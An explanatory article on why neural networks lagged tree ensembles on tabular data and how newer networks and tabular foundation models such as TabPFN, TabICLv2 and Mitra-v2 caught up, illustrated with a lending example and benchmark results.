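Useless columns hurt an MLP more than a tree, and Grinsztajn and colleagues suspected that this is because the MLP gives no special status to the columns as recorded. To test this, they rotated the datasets, replacing the columns with an equal number of new ones, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. A rotation keeps the distances between rows and loses no information, since the opposite rotation restores the table. But a new column might be part income, part age and part missed payments.

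Applying the same random rotation to the training and test rows left only the ResNet's accuracy unchanged. The other models became less accurate, and the ranking reversed, putting the networks above the trees and the ResNet above the FT-Transformer.

A small example shows what a rotation does to a tree. Suppose a lender approves everyone with an above-average income. Let x be income and z be age, both rescaled so that the average is 0 and the spread is equal. The rule is x > 0, and a tree reproduces it with one split. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces x and z with

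u = (x + z)/√2 and v = (z − x)/√2.

Income is now (u − v)/√2, so the rule becomes u > v. This boundary is diagonal, but a tree can only split parallel to the axes. If applicants are spread evenly over a square in u and v, the single split u > 0 misclassifies 25% of them. More splits turn the boundary into a staircase. With k equal steps, the error rate is 1/(4k), so 25 steps, which take 49 splits, still misclassify 1%. Adding leaves also means that each prediction is based on fewer training rows.

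For an MLP the two tables are equivalent. A unit with a weight of 1 on income and 0 on age computes the same sum as a unit with weights of 0.71 on u and −0.71 on v. Training finds either set of weights equally easily, as Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*. Each update to a first-layer unit's weights is a weighted sum of input rows, so rotating the rows rotates the updates in the same way. If the random starting weights favour no direction, networks trained on the two tables make the same predictions, apart from differences caused by the random start. A learning method with this property is called rotationally invariant.

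Rotational invariance is a disadvantage on tables because the columns people record are usually meaningful on their own. A rule about income alone is more plausible than a rule about 0.6 times income plus 0.8 times shoe size, but a rotationally invariant method initially favors neither rule. It has to learn from the data which directions matter, and every useless column adds more directions to rule out.

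Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, put a number on the price. Let n be the number of columns and ε a target error rate below 1/8. For any rotationally invariant method, there is at least one problem with the following two properties:

- The label depends only on whether a single column exceeds a threshold.
- To reach the error rate ε with a probability above 99%, the method needs a number of examples at least proportional to n/ε.

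A good feature selection method needs a number of training examples proportional only to log n, where n is the number of columns. Going from 10 columns to 1,000 multiplies that number by 3, whereas a requirement proportional to n would grow by a factor of 100.

The proof rotates a problem known to be hard. For any method, some problem whose two classes lie on either side of a flat boundary in n dimensions requires on the order of n/ε examples. The table can be rotated until that boundary is at right angles to the first column, so that the label depends on that column alone. This should make the problem easy, but a rotationally invariant method still needs just as many examples, because its predictions are the same before and after the rotation.

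The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that one such problem exists, but a lender's table may not resemble it. It applies to MLPs trained by ordinary gradient descent from starting weights that favour no direction. It also does not divide models neatly into trees and networks, because two versions of the same linear model can differ in rotational invariance. Ng compared two versions of logistic regression, a linear model, on 100 training examples with one relevant column. The rotationally invariant version penalised the squares of the weights, and its error quickly approached 50% as the number of columns rose towards 1,000. The other version penalised their absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero, and its error stayed very low.

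Bounds of this kind are most informative when a table has more columns than rows, which few benchmark tables do. Warmuth and colleagues extended the theory to tables with many more rows than columns. In their idealised problem, the target is a single column plus random noise, and the columns are uncorrelated and equally scaled. With d columns, m rows per column and noise of variance σ² (the signal has variance 1), the average error of a rotationally invariant method is at least

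(d − 1)/d × σ²/(σ² + m).

The error here is the squared distance from the best possible prediction. For 1,024 columns, 120 rows per column and noise as strong as the signal, the formula gives an error of 0.0083. A simple linear method that takes larger steps on weights that are already large provably has an error of at most 0.0012 with 99.9% probability. The first error is therefore at least seven times as large, but with almost 123,000 rows both are small.

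An experiment with images of clothing produced a more noticeable difference. Warmuth and colleagues changed only the input layer of an MLP, replacing each weight with the product of two trainable numbers. This breaks the rotational invariance and speeds up the growth of weights that are already large. Both versions classified 85% of the images correctly. When the researchers doubled the number of inputs by adding random pixels, the modified network stayed at 85% and the ordinary one fell to 71%.

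In practice, many networks are not exactly rotationally invariant, because popular training methods such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight separately. This does not necessarily help, because in the linear problems that Warmuth and colleagues analysed, such methods moved away from solutions that use few columns and learned the noise before the signal.

The physics data confirm the main pattern. When Finke and colleagues rotated their four columns, the boosted trees' peak score halved, while the network's fell by only about 2 points. Training with Adam may explain the network's small drop. After a rotation that also mixed in three noise columns, only the network did better than chance.

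Principal component analysis, a common way of condensing a table, replaces the columns with weighted sums of them. Ng notes that any method becomes rotationally invariant if this is its first step, provided nobody has rescaled the columns beforehand. A lender who condenses a table this way before training boosted trees may therefore lose one of the main reasons for using them.

### Order without distance

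Trees have another bias that these experiments did not isolate. A split depends only on the order of the values in a column, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the available splits unchanged. Taking logarithms is an example:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€ thousand) | 20 | 30 | 60 | 400 |
| Logarithm of income (base 10) | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.78 | 2.60 |
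| Income, standardised | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.43 | 1.72 |
| Logarithm, standardised | −0.98 | −0.63 | −0.02 | 1.63 |

On either scale, a tree can separate the first person from the rest, the first two from the last two, or the fourth from the rest. The reduction in error depends only on which rows fall on each side, so the algorithm picks the same first split and the same later splits on both scales.

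The predictions for new rows can still differ slightly. Suppose each tree isolates the fourth person and places its threshold halfway between the neighbouring values. The threshold is 230 on the original scale and 2.19 on the logarithmic scale, or an income of about 155. A new applicant who earns 200 would join the three lower earners in the first tree and the top earner in the second.

A network is much more sensitive to the choice of scale. Standardising a column (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) does not remove the difference between the two scales, because the one large income still squeezes the other three together on the original scale. The first and third people are 0.25 standard deviations apart on the original scale and 0.96 on the logarithmic one. If their outcomes differ, the network's output has to be almost four times as steep to separate them using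 the original column, and networks learn steep functions late in training.

*An Inductive Bias for Tabular Deep Learning* links networks' bias toward smooth functions to the jagged targets in tables. It reports that rescaling columns, or replacing their values with ranks, can make the target smoother and so improve a network's predictions. But these transformations can lose information or make training harder, so someone has to tune them for each column, a step that trees don't need.

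However, sensitivity to scale cannot explain much of the gap in Grinsztajn and colleagues' benchmark. They transformed each numerical column before giving it to the networks, using the order of the values to spread them along a bell curve, and the trees still performed better. A lender who feeds raw incomes to an MLP would put it at a further disadvantage that the benchmark did not measure.

The benchmark could not measure the effect of missing values either, because it had removed them. For each split it considers, XGBoost tries sending the rows with a missing value to the left and to the right, and keeps the direction that gives the smaller loss. This helps when the absence of a value is informative, for example if customers without a credit score are mostly people who never had one. An ordinary MLP needs a number in every cell, so someone has to decide how to fill in the missing values.

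### Changing the network

None of these biases limits what a neural network can represent. A large enough MLP can approximate a step as closely as needed and ignore any column, but it has to learn to do both from the training rows, whereas a tree does both by construction. This fits the finding that the gap usually narrowed when Grinsztajn and colleagues enlarged the training sets to 50,000 rows, since a bias matters less when there is more data to correct it.

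If the explanation is right, a network with different biases should catch up with trees on the same tables. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, using 16 of the classification datasets from the 2022 benchmark. They replaced the usual activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit, with a curve made of short straight pieces and around 50 adjustable points. An outer training loop adjusted the curve to improve predictions on held-out rows.

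The ordinary MLPs generally did worse than boosted trees, but learned activation functions eliminated the gap. A variant that applied a separate learned function to each input column did best and sometimes beat the trees. On the *electricity* dataset, it produced sharp boundaries parallel to the axes, much like a tree's. Using a separate function for each column also breaks rotational invariance, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from sharper boundaries and how much from treating the columns individually.

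In the same study, the learned functions barely improved accuracy on image classification, and those that started from the standard function stayed close to the smooth versions already in common use. Researchers had developed the standard designs largely on images, so it is not surprising that they fit images better than tables. When Teney and colleagues randomly disturbed the weights of the trained networks, the best design still produced more complex functions than the ordinary MLP. They concluded that the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture and is not an unavoidable result of gradient descent.

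The 16 datasets also differed in how complex the most accurate functions were. The ordinary MLP did well where simple functions were most accurate, and the learned functions helped more where complex ones were. A lender would need to try both kinds of model to know which kind of dataset it has.

Networks that learn in context are further evidence that the biases belong to particular network designs. *Fine-tuned In-Context Learning Transformers are Excellent Tabular Data Classifiers* (2024) examined *electricity* and *eye movements*, two datasets from the 2022 benchmark on which trees had far outperformed the single-table networks. Its fine-tuned transformers, one of them a version of TabPFN, performed more like the trees than like the other networks.

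They also seem robust to irrelevant columns. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) added such columns to synthetic tables, and TabPFN's accuracy stayed high while its attention remained concentrated on the informative ones. On real data, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets, with and without added noise columns. The noise lowered TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.845 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.821, so TabPFN kept nearly all of its lead.

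## How did neural networks catch up?

Neural networks caught up in two ways. Some researchers improved networks trained on a single table by working on their difficulty fitting jagged functions, their need for long tuning and their lack of built-in averaging. By 2024, MLPs were competitive with boosted trees. Other researchers built tabular foundation models by pretraining one network on millions of synthetic tables, and these models have since overtaken the trees.

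### Better inputs for an MLP

An MLP is slow to learn sharp jumps. In *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*, Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko (2022) kept the MLP unchanged but replaced each input number with a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the network combined any columns.

Their first embedding, piecewise-linear encoding, cuts a column's range into bins. For a bin that runs from a to b, a value x becomes

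0 if x < a, (x − a)/(b − a) if a ≤ x < b, and 1 if x ≥ b.

(For values beyond the outermost edges, the middle formula continues below 0 or above 1.) Suppose the lender cuts income at 20, 30, 36 and 60:

| Applicant | Income (€ thousand) | Bin 20–30 | Bin 30–36 | Bin 36–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 44 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 28 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 35 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |

A weight of −25 on the second number lowers the prediction by 25 points between incomes of 30 and 36 and changes nothing elsewhere. With a narrower bin, the same weight would make a steeper step. The bin edges can be chosen to put equal numbers of training rows in each bin, or they can be the thresholds of a small decision tree grown on that column alone, so that the network starts with cuts a tree would have made.

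The second embedding is periodic and turns x into sin(2πcx) and cos(2πcx) for several frequencies c, which training adjusts along with the weights. At high frequencies, two similar incomes can get very different values, so a target that varies rapidly with income becomes a smoother function of the new inputs. The initial spread of the frequencies matters a good deal and needs tuning. Both embeddings transform each column separately before the MLP mixes the columns, so they also break the MLP's rotational invariance.

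Gorishniy and colleagues tested the idea on 11 datasets, mostly ones that favoured trees, and averaged several copies of every model. The plain MLP had an average rank of 8.5. With periodic embeddings and a small extra layer, its rank was 3.0, compared with 3.6 for CatBoost and 4.6 for XGBoost. The ranks varied by two or three places between datasets, so the results are weak evidence that the modified MLP is better than CatBoost, but strong evidence that it is better than the plain MLP. XGBoost got no benefit from periodic features on the three datasets where the researchers tried them, presumably because trees already handle sharp changes well.

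Bins also make a network less sensitive to the scale of its columns. On one dataset, the plain MLP's error was 13.1 with raw columns, 5.9 after standardising them and 5.7 after spreading out their values by rank. With piecewise-linear encoding, the choice of preprocessing mattered much less.

### Better defaults and cheap averaging

Kadra and colleagues had to search for MLP settings separately for each table. In *Better by Default*, Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024) did much of this searching in advance. They improved the MLP's design, called the result RealMLP, and found default settings that worked well across 118 datasets. They tested those defaults on 90 other datasets and on the 2022 benchmark that had favoured trees.

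RealMLP, a neural network, was competitive with boosted trees on tables of 1,000 to 500,000 rows and offered a better balance of time and accuracy than other networks. Holzmüller and colleagues also chose new default settings for boosted trees by the method they had used for RealMLP, and combining the two families with these defaults produced excellent results without any tuning. A lender with little time may find this combination more useful than knowing which family is more accurate.

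The remaining handicap was averaging, since training 32 MLPs in order to average them costs up to 32 times as much as training one. TabM puts the 32 networks inside one. In each layer, the *i*-th network, or member, computes

lᵢ(xᵢ) = sᵢ ⊙ (W(rᵢ ⊙ xᵢ)) + bᵢ,

where xᵢ is that member's current list of numbers for the row and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. All the members share the large weight matrix W. Each has its own scaling vectors rᵢ and sᵢ and its own offsets bᵢ. The formula gives member *i* a weight matrix of its own, W ⊙ (sᵢrᵢᵀ), without storing it. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, 32 separate networks would need about 8.4 million parameters, and TabM needs about 311,000.

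The members differ because the first layer's rᵢ starts as a random list of ones and minus ones, while all the other scaling vectors start as ones. The unit from the first section, 0.5 × missed payments − 0.02 × income, gives 0.3 for applicant D, who has two missed payments and an income of 35. A member whose rᵢ flips the sign of income starts with 0.5 × missed payments + 0.02 × income, which gives 1.7. Training then changes each member differently, and TabM averages their predictions.

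*TabM* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2024) compared these choices on 46 datasets. The model with shared W used less memory and predicted better than 32 separate MLPs trained side by side, so the sharing seems to restrain overfitting. The individual members looked more overfitted than a plain MLP, and even the best of them did no better than one. But their average generalised much better, similar to how averaging works in a random forest.

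Training stops when the ensemble's average prediction performs best on the validation data, regardless of how the individual members perform. This is one reason for the gain over the usual procedure, which tunes and stops each network separately and then averages their predictions.

Two large datasets give an idea of the price. The TabM in this comparison also uses piecewise-linear embeddings, and the errors are root mean squared errors:

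| | Map routing (6.5 million rows, 986 columns) | Training time | Weather (13 million rows, 103 columns) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.1601 | 28 min | 1.4234 | 10 min |
| Plain MLP | 0.1592 | 15 min | 1.4842 | 15 min |
| FT-Transformer | 0.1594 | 45.5 h | 1.4409 | 13.5 h |
| TabM | 0.1583 | 2 h | 1.4090 | 1.3 h |

TabM had the smallest error on both, about 1% lower than XGBoost's, but took roughly four times as long to train on one and eight times as long on the other. The transformer took far longer to train and was less accurate than TabM.

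### Learning to predict from invented tables

All of these networks start from random weights on each new table, so everything they know about the lender's borrowers comes from the lender's rows. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, proposed a way to bring in experience from elsewhere, the prior-data fitted network. It works as follows:

1. Write a program that draws a random data-generating process and then draws a table from it. The distribution over processes is the prior.
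2. Draw a table and hide the labels of some of its rows.
3. Give a transformer the labelled rows, together with the features of the other rows, and have it output a probability for each possible value of the hidden labels.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to reduce the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. Repeat with millions of new tables.
5. Freeze the weights. For a real table, supply the labelled rows and the row to predict, and read off the answer.

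The last step is in-context learning, and it takes a single pass through the network.

The answer approximates a quantity from Bayesian statistics called the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | data) dt.

Here x is the new row, y its unknown label and t a possible data-generating process. The first factor is what process t predicts for the new row. The second is the probability of t given the labelled rows. The integral averages the predictions of all the processes, giving more weight to those that fit the data.

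Suppose the prior contains only two equally likely rules for predicting who defaults, one based on missed payments and one on income. If the lender's labelled rows are four times as probable under the first rule, the posterior weights are 0.8 and 0.2. For a new applicant, the first rule gives a 0.9 probability of default and the second gives 0.1. The posterior predictive probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Using only the more likely rule would give 0.9, which ignores the chance that the rule is wrong.

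Training on log loss leads to the same number. Imagine that the synthetic tables include many copies of the lender's labelled rows, each with the same new applicant. In 74% of them the hidden label is a default. A network that always answers q has an average loss of

−0.74 ln q − 0.26 ln(1 − q).

The expected log loss is 0.69 for q = 0.5 and 0.68 for q = 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 0.57 at q = 0.74. The network therefore does best by reporting 0.74, although it never lists the rules or calculates their weights. Müller and colleagues proved in general that the log loss over synthetic tables equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between the exact posterior predictive distribution and the network's output. Lowering the loss therefore always brings the output closer, on average, to the exact distribution.

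In practice, the same table almost never comes up twice, so the network has to generalise from similar ones, and with limited size and training it will not reach the minimum. The approximation can still be very good. Müller and colleagues found the network's predictions almost indistinguishable from the exact ones for Gaussian processes, a family of smooth random functions whose exact posterior is known. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar test with a prior simple enough to solve exactly, and the transformer again came very close to the right answer.

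But these tests used data from the prior itself, and the proof also covers only synthetic tables, not a lender's records. If real borrowers behave in ways that the prior makes very unlikely, even a perfect approximation will give poor predictions. A tabular foundation model's inductive bias therefore depends heavily on the program that generates the synthetic tables, and its designers can change that bias by changing the program.

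Most such programs use structural causal models, in which some variables determine others. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by the company that develops TabPFN, describes the procedure. The program picks the number of rows and columns and draws a random network of arrows between variables, without loops. It fills the variables that have no arrows pointing to them with noise, then computes each of the others from the variables that point to it, using a randomly chosen function. Finally, it picks some variables as features and one as the target. One such table might be structured like the loan records, with income affecting missed payments and both affecting default. Prior Labs also added tables with fast oscillations, spatial patterns, changes over time, and test rows outside the range of the training rows.

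A prior can also contain trees. *Mitra* (2025) mixed structural causal models with tables whose targets come from decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting. It evaluated each candidate prior by how well a network trained on it alone predicted real data, and by how much variety it added to the mixture. Pretraining on this mixture exposes a network to jagged functions with cuts parallel to the axes, so it can learn some of a tree's bias while remaining a transformer.

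### TabPFN, from a thousand rows to a million

TabPFN is the best-known series of prior-data fitted networks. The table gives the maximum sizes that its developers recommend or have validated for each main release:

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| 2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million for classification, 11 million for regression |
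| 2.5 (2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million and 10 million |
| 3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 200 (2,000 with 100,000 rows) | 53 million and 58 million |
| 3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million for both tasks |

Version 1 treated each row as one item and handled only classification on clean numerical tables. Version 2 treated each cell as an item and alternated attention between rows and columns. It could also handle categories, missing values and regression. According to Prior Labs, version 2 was the first tabular foundation model to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks.

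Treating cells as items takes a lot of computation, which grows as n²m + nm² for a table with n rows and m columns. Version 3 returned to one item per row, using a design that a rival model, TabICL, had introduced. The network first encodes each column, using 128 learned summary vectors to avoid comparing every row with every other. It then condenses each row into a single list of numbers, and rows attend to one another only after that. The computation now grows as n² + nm², which is about 90 times less for a table with 100,000 rows and 100 columns.

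Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a wider network, trained on classification and regression together, with new ways of encoding each cell. The first is a set of Fourier features. The network multiplies the standardised value by 32 learned frequencies and takes sines and cosines, much as the periodic embeddings of 2022 did. This helps with categorical columns that have many values. If a table codes 4,000 postcodes as the numbers 1 to 4,000, neighbouring codes are less than a thousandth of a standard deviation apart. A weighted sum changes very little between neighbouring codes, but a high-frequency sine or cosine can change enough to distinguish them.

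The second encoding uses ranks. ECDF stands for empirical cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of training values at or below a given value. TabPFN-3.5 uses a version called the midrank, the share of training values below the given one plus half the share equal to it. For the four incomes from the previous section:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€ thousand) | 20 | 30 | 60 | 400 |
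| Income, standardised | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.43 | 1.72 |
| Midrank | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.875 |

With midranks, the one large income no longer squeezes the others together. Taking logarithms does not change the midranks, just as it does not change the splits available to a tree. The network expands each midrank into slow sine and cosine waves and adds the result to the cell's encoding, so it also receives the order information that trees have always used.

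The network is still sensitive to scale because it also receives the standardised values. This is deliberate, since the size of an income can matter as well as its rank. Version 3 already used some rank information, applying rank-based transformations to the columns for some of the copies it averages, but version 3.5 drops this step. Prior Labs also changed the network's width, training and prior in the same release, so the overall improvement over version 3 does not show how much the rank features contribute.

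TabPFN-3.5 also uses averaging. By default, it combines eight predictions, each made with the table's contents in a different order.

### Two different designs

TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2 also learn from synthetic tables, but they differ from TabPFN-3.5 in size, how they process a table, and what they do when given a new table.

| | TabPFN-3.5 | TabICLv2 | Mitra-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 220 million | about 28 million | about 77 million |
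| Items that attend to one another | Condensed rows | Condensed rows | Cells, across rows and columns |
| Training on the new table | None | None | Up to 50 steps for each of eight copies |
| Output for regression | Probabilities for fixed bins | 999 quantiles | Probabilities for 1,000 bins |

TabICLv2 is the successor to TabICL, whose row-condensing design TabPFN-3 adopted. Its main architectural contribution addresses attention fading, in which a relevant row gets less weight as the number of rows grows. Attention turns scores into weights by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Suppose one training row is relevant to a new applicant and has a score 5 points above all the others. Among 100 rows it gets 60% of the weight, but among 10,000 it gets only 1.5%, because the irrelevant rows add more to the total. Multiplying the scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of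 the number of rows counteracts this. If the factor is 1 for 100 rows, it is 2 for 10,000, and the relevant row then gets 69% of the weight.

*TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) used a learned version of this factor that also depends on the row being compared with the others. In an artificial test, the network had to find one relevant training row among a growing number of irrelevant ones. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the learned factor, even with 15,000 irrelevant rows, but fell without any such factor. The learned factor lets a network trained mostly on small tables work on much larger ones, and TabPFN-3 adopted the same method.

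TabICLv2 is also the easiest of the three to study. Qu and colleagues released the code for generating its synthetic tables and for pretraining, which takes 24.5 days on a single H100 data-centre graphics processor. When they pretrained the new network on synthetic tables from the older TabICL prior, it did substantially worse. Performance therefore depended on the synthetic data as well as the architecture, as one would expect if the prior supplies much of the inductive bias.

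In *Mitra-v2 Technical Report*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept attention between cells. In pretraining, 70% of the tables came from two kinds of causal model and 30% from five kinds of tree-based generator. They chose these shares by hand and found that changing them made little difference to accuracy, so the exact shares may matter less than having a varied mix.

The biggest difference is that Mitra-v2's developers recommend fine-tuning its weights on the new table rather than relying on in-context learning alone. Eight copies of the model are fine-tuned, each with a different eighth of the rows held out, and their predictions are averaged. This takes about nine minutes for a typical benchmark dataset, while TabPFN-3 takes seconds. A "default" result for Mitra-v2 therefore involves training on the user's table, unlike one for TabPFN.

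Mitra-v2 also needs workarounds for large tables, since its pretraining tables had at most 5,120 labelled rows and 50 columns. It uses at most 16,384 or 32,768 training rows when predicting, depending on the task. For regression on tables with more than 256 columns, it first replaces the columns with 256 weighted sums of them. This mixes the recorded columns and obscures their individual meanings, much as a rotation does.

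The limit on rows can increase errors. When Tao and colleagues raised it from 512 to 32,768 on six large classification datasets without changing the fine-tuning, errors fell by 28% on average. On two of the three largest datasets, errors were still falling at 32,768 rows.

### What the new models cost

Boosted trees still take less computing time on large tables. Prior Labs reports that above 128,000 training rows, doubling the number of rows quadruples the time TabPFN-3.5 needs. One copy of TabPFN-3 takes about 107 seconds to process a million training rows on an H100 GPU. Running the default eight copies one after another would take about 14 minutes, and TabPFN-3.5 can take up to twice as long. In the TabM comparison, XGBoost trained on 13 million weather records in ten minutes, although on different hardware.

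Once training ends, a boosted-tree model no longer needs the training rows, whereas an in-context learner has to process them to make any prediction. Caching avoids repeating this work by processing the training rows once and storing the intermediate results that new rows will need. With TabPFN-3's cache, each new row takes between 0.1 and 3 milliseconds when rows arrive in batches of 100. Caching also speeds up explanations, which require many predictions. For a million training rows, however, the cache takes 7 gigabytes per copy, or 56 for all eight, and the lender has to rebuild it whenever the records change.

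Tabular foundation models can be made to use less time and memory. Qu and colleagues got TabICLv2 to process a million rows and 500 columns in 450 seconds with less than 50 gigabytes of graphics memory, by moving intermediate results to disk. Prior Labs offers a smaller version of TabPFN-3.5 that runs up to six times faster and is slightly less accurate. The company can also distil a foundation model by training an MLP or a tree ensemble to imitate it on one particular table. The distilled model runs on an ordinary processor in under a millisecond and keeps most of the accuracy. One reason Prior Labs gives for distillation is that some regulators require familiar kinds of model. A lender could then deploy trees trained to copy a neural network.

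Licences may decide whether the lender can use these models before speed does. The code for TabPFN-3.5 is open source, but the free licence for its weights forbids commercial and production use, including using its predictions in a company's internal commercial decisions. The lender may test the model on its own records, but it needs a commercial licence to use it to decide on D's application. Prior Labs offers the most accurate version, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, only through its paid services and keeps its workings secret. Mitra-v2's weights and code are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

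### Language models are a different case

Like TabPFN, a chatbot such as Claude is a transformer that can learn from examples in its input. But it was pretrained largely to predict text, while TabPFN was pretrained entirely to predict hidden labels in tables. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (August 2026), Garnelo and Czarnecki tested what difference this makes by giving Claude Opus 4.6 small tables as text and asking it to classify the test rows in a single pass, without tools or fine-tuning.

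They first had to check whether the language model had memorised the datasets. They removed every training row of one class, then tested each method on rows of that class. A method that learns only from the supplied examples cannot predict a class missing from them, and all eight classical methods scored zero. The language model identified the missing class almost perfectly on two famous datasets, on irises and breast cancer, so it must have memorised them. After this and other checks, 11 of the 19 datasets remained.

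They then tested four popular explanations for poor performance, and none held up:

- **Overlapping classes.** Moving the classes fully apart helped the language model only a little, while all the classical methods succeeded.
- **Tables written as text.** When one column contained the answer, the model found and copied it almost without error, even among 60 columns.
- **Long numbers.** Rounding the values to one decimal place made no difference.
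- **Too many predictions at once.** Neither did asking for a half or a quarter as many.

The number of columns did matter. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced each table's columns with random weighted sums of those columns, and varied the number of sums. The classical methods did as well or better as the number rose, because more sums preserve more of the original information. The language model was the only one of the nine methods to get worse. With about 16 columns or more, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. The same happened with synthetic data that had only two real dimensions spread over as many as 64 columns.

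On tables with two columns, the model's predictions closely matched those of simple methods that compare a new point with nearby training points, agreeing with the best of them on about 91% of cases. On wider tables, none of 252 classical models agreed with it on more than 65% of cases, so it is still unclear how it made those predictions. The model's own explanations are little help. When asked to explain its rule on 20 two-column tasks, it gave a rule that didn't match the data in 14 of them, including four where its predictions were largely right.

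The evidence for the effect of columns is good but narrow. Accuracy fell consistently across datasets, but its overall correlation with the number of columns was modest, at −0.21. Random sums have no names or meanings, so the model could not use anything it may have learned about how income relates to default. Nearly all the tests used one model from February 2026, and newer ones may do better. Garnelo works for Fundamental, a company that sells a tabular foundation model, so she has a commercial interest in the result.

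Size and cost are separate obstacles. Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 numerical columns would take about 16 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. Claude could accept only one million, and each attempt would have cost about $80 at the prices of the time. A language model allowed to run code could avoid both problems by training boosted trees on the table or calling TabPFN, but then the trees or TabPFN would be making the predictions.

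## Which models win now, and on which tables?

Tabular foundation models now usually give the best predictions on tables of up to about 100,000 rows where a random split is a fair test. Well-tuned single-table networks tend to lead on larger tables, often with boosted trees close behind. For groups absent from the training data, the best foundation models at most match tuned networks. The evidence comes mainly from four benchmarks published in 2025 and 2026, which differ in their datasets, how much tuning they allowed and which model versions they tested.

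### TabArena from 2025 to late 2026

TabArena includes only IID tasks. Erickson and colleagues reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, data that is not naturally tabular (such as images), tasks without a real predictive purpose, and tables with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training rows. Most of the tables behind the earlier debate did not meet these criteria. About a quarter of the datasets in Grinsztajn and colleagues' benchmark did, and only 7% of those that McElfresh and colleagues used.

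At the launch in 2025, averaging several configurations lifted RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM above CatBoost. Networks therefore performed about as well as boosted trees. TabPFN version 2 already won by a wide margin on the 33 datasets small enough for it. An ensemble that mixed all the kinds of model beat every individual model, which is why Erickson and colleagues called the contest between trees and deep learning a "false dichotomy".

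Fifteen months later the top of the leaderboard looked very different. Prior Labs published these standings on 14 September 2026 (an Elo of 1000 is the level of an untuned random forest):

| Model | Kind | Elo | Improvability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | Foundation model, paid service | 1910 | 4.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1866 | 7.0% |
| TabFM+ | System built on TabFM | 1823 | 5.8% |
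| AutoGluon 1.6, four hours | Ensemble of many models | 1786 | 8.2% |
| TabFM | Foundation model from Google | 1780 | 6.1% |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1631 | 11.0% |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1565 | 11.8% |
| RealMLP, tuned and averaged | Single-table network | 1474 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | Boosted trees | 1404 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned and averaged | Boosted trees | 1394 | 16.1% |
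| CatBoost, default settings | Boosted trees | 1355 | 16.9% |
| XGBoost, tuned and averaged | Boosted trees | 1352 | 17.1% |

Every entry in the top ten was either a foundation model or a system that combines models automatically, and AutoGluon's mixture contains foundation models. The order among the leaders is uncertain because the 95% intervals for TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM+ overlap almost completely. The order also changes quickly. TabPFN-3, released in May, was 235 points behind its successor by September, and other models may well lead within months. The comparison does not include Mitra-v2. The gap between the leading foundation models and the boosted trees is much larger than these uncertainties.

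### How much more accurate are the winners?

Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 leads TabFM by 84 Elo points (the table implies 86). By the Elo formula, TabPFN-3.5 would be expected to win on about 62% of datasets and TabFM on the other 38%. TabPFN-3.5 leads tuned and averaged LightGBM by 462 points, which gives it an expected win rate of about 93%.

The company reports that TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, the paid version, has a 96% win rate over RealMLP, the best model on TabArena that is not a foundation model. The ordinary TabPFN-3.5 leads RealMLP by 392 points, which corresponds to a 91% win rate.

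Improvability measures the size of the wins, which neither figure does. CatBoost's 16.1% means that the best entry on each dataset had, on average, an error 16.1% lower than CatBoost's. For TabPFN-3.5 the figure is 7.0%. Dividing 0.839 by 0.930 gives 0.90, so TabPFN-3.5's errors were roughly 10% lower than those of tuned and averaged CatBoost, though this is approximate because averages of ratios do not combine exactly. If the lender's CatBoost model has an AUROC of 0.80, its error is 0.20, and a 10% reduction would bring that to 0.18. The chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random reliable borrower would rise from 80% to 82%. A bank with 100,000 loans would probably value that gain, but nobody could detect it from how a single application was handled.

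Percentage reductions in error can also exaggerate small differences. On two TabArena datasets, one about contaminated hazelnut spread and the other about bankrupt Polish companies, AUROCs are already above 0.997. Going from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the remaining error. According to Prior Labs, these two datasets account for most of TabFM+'s advantage over TabPFN-3.5 in improvability.

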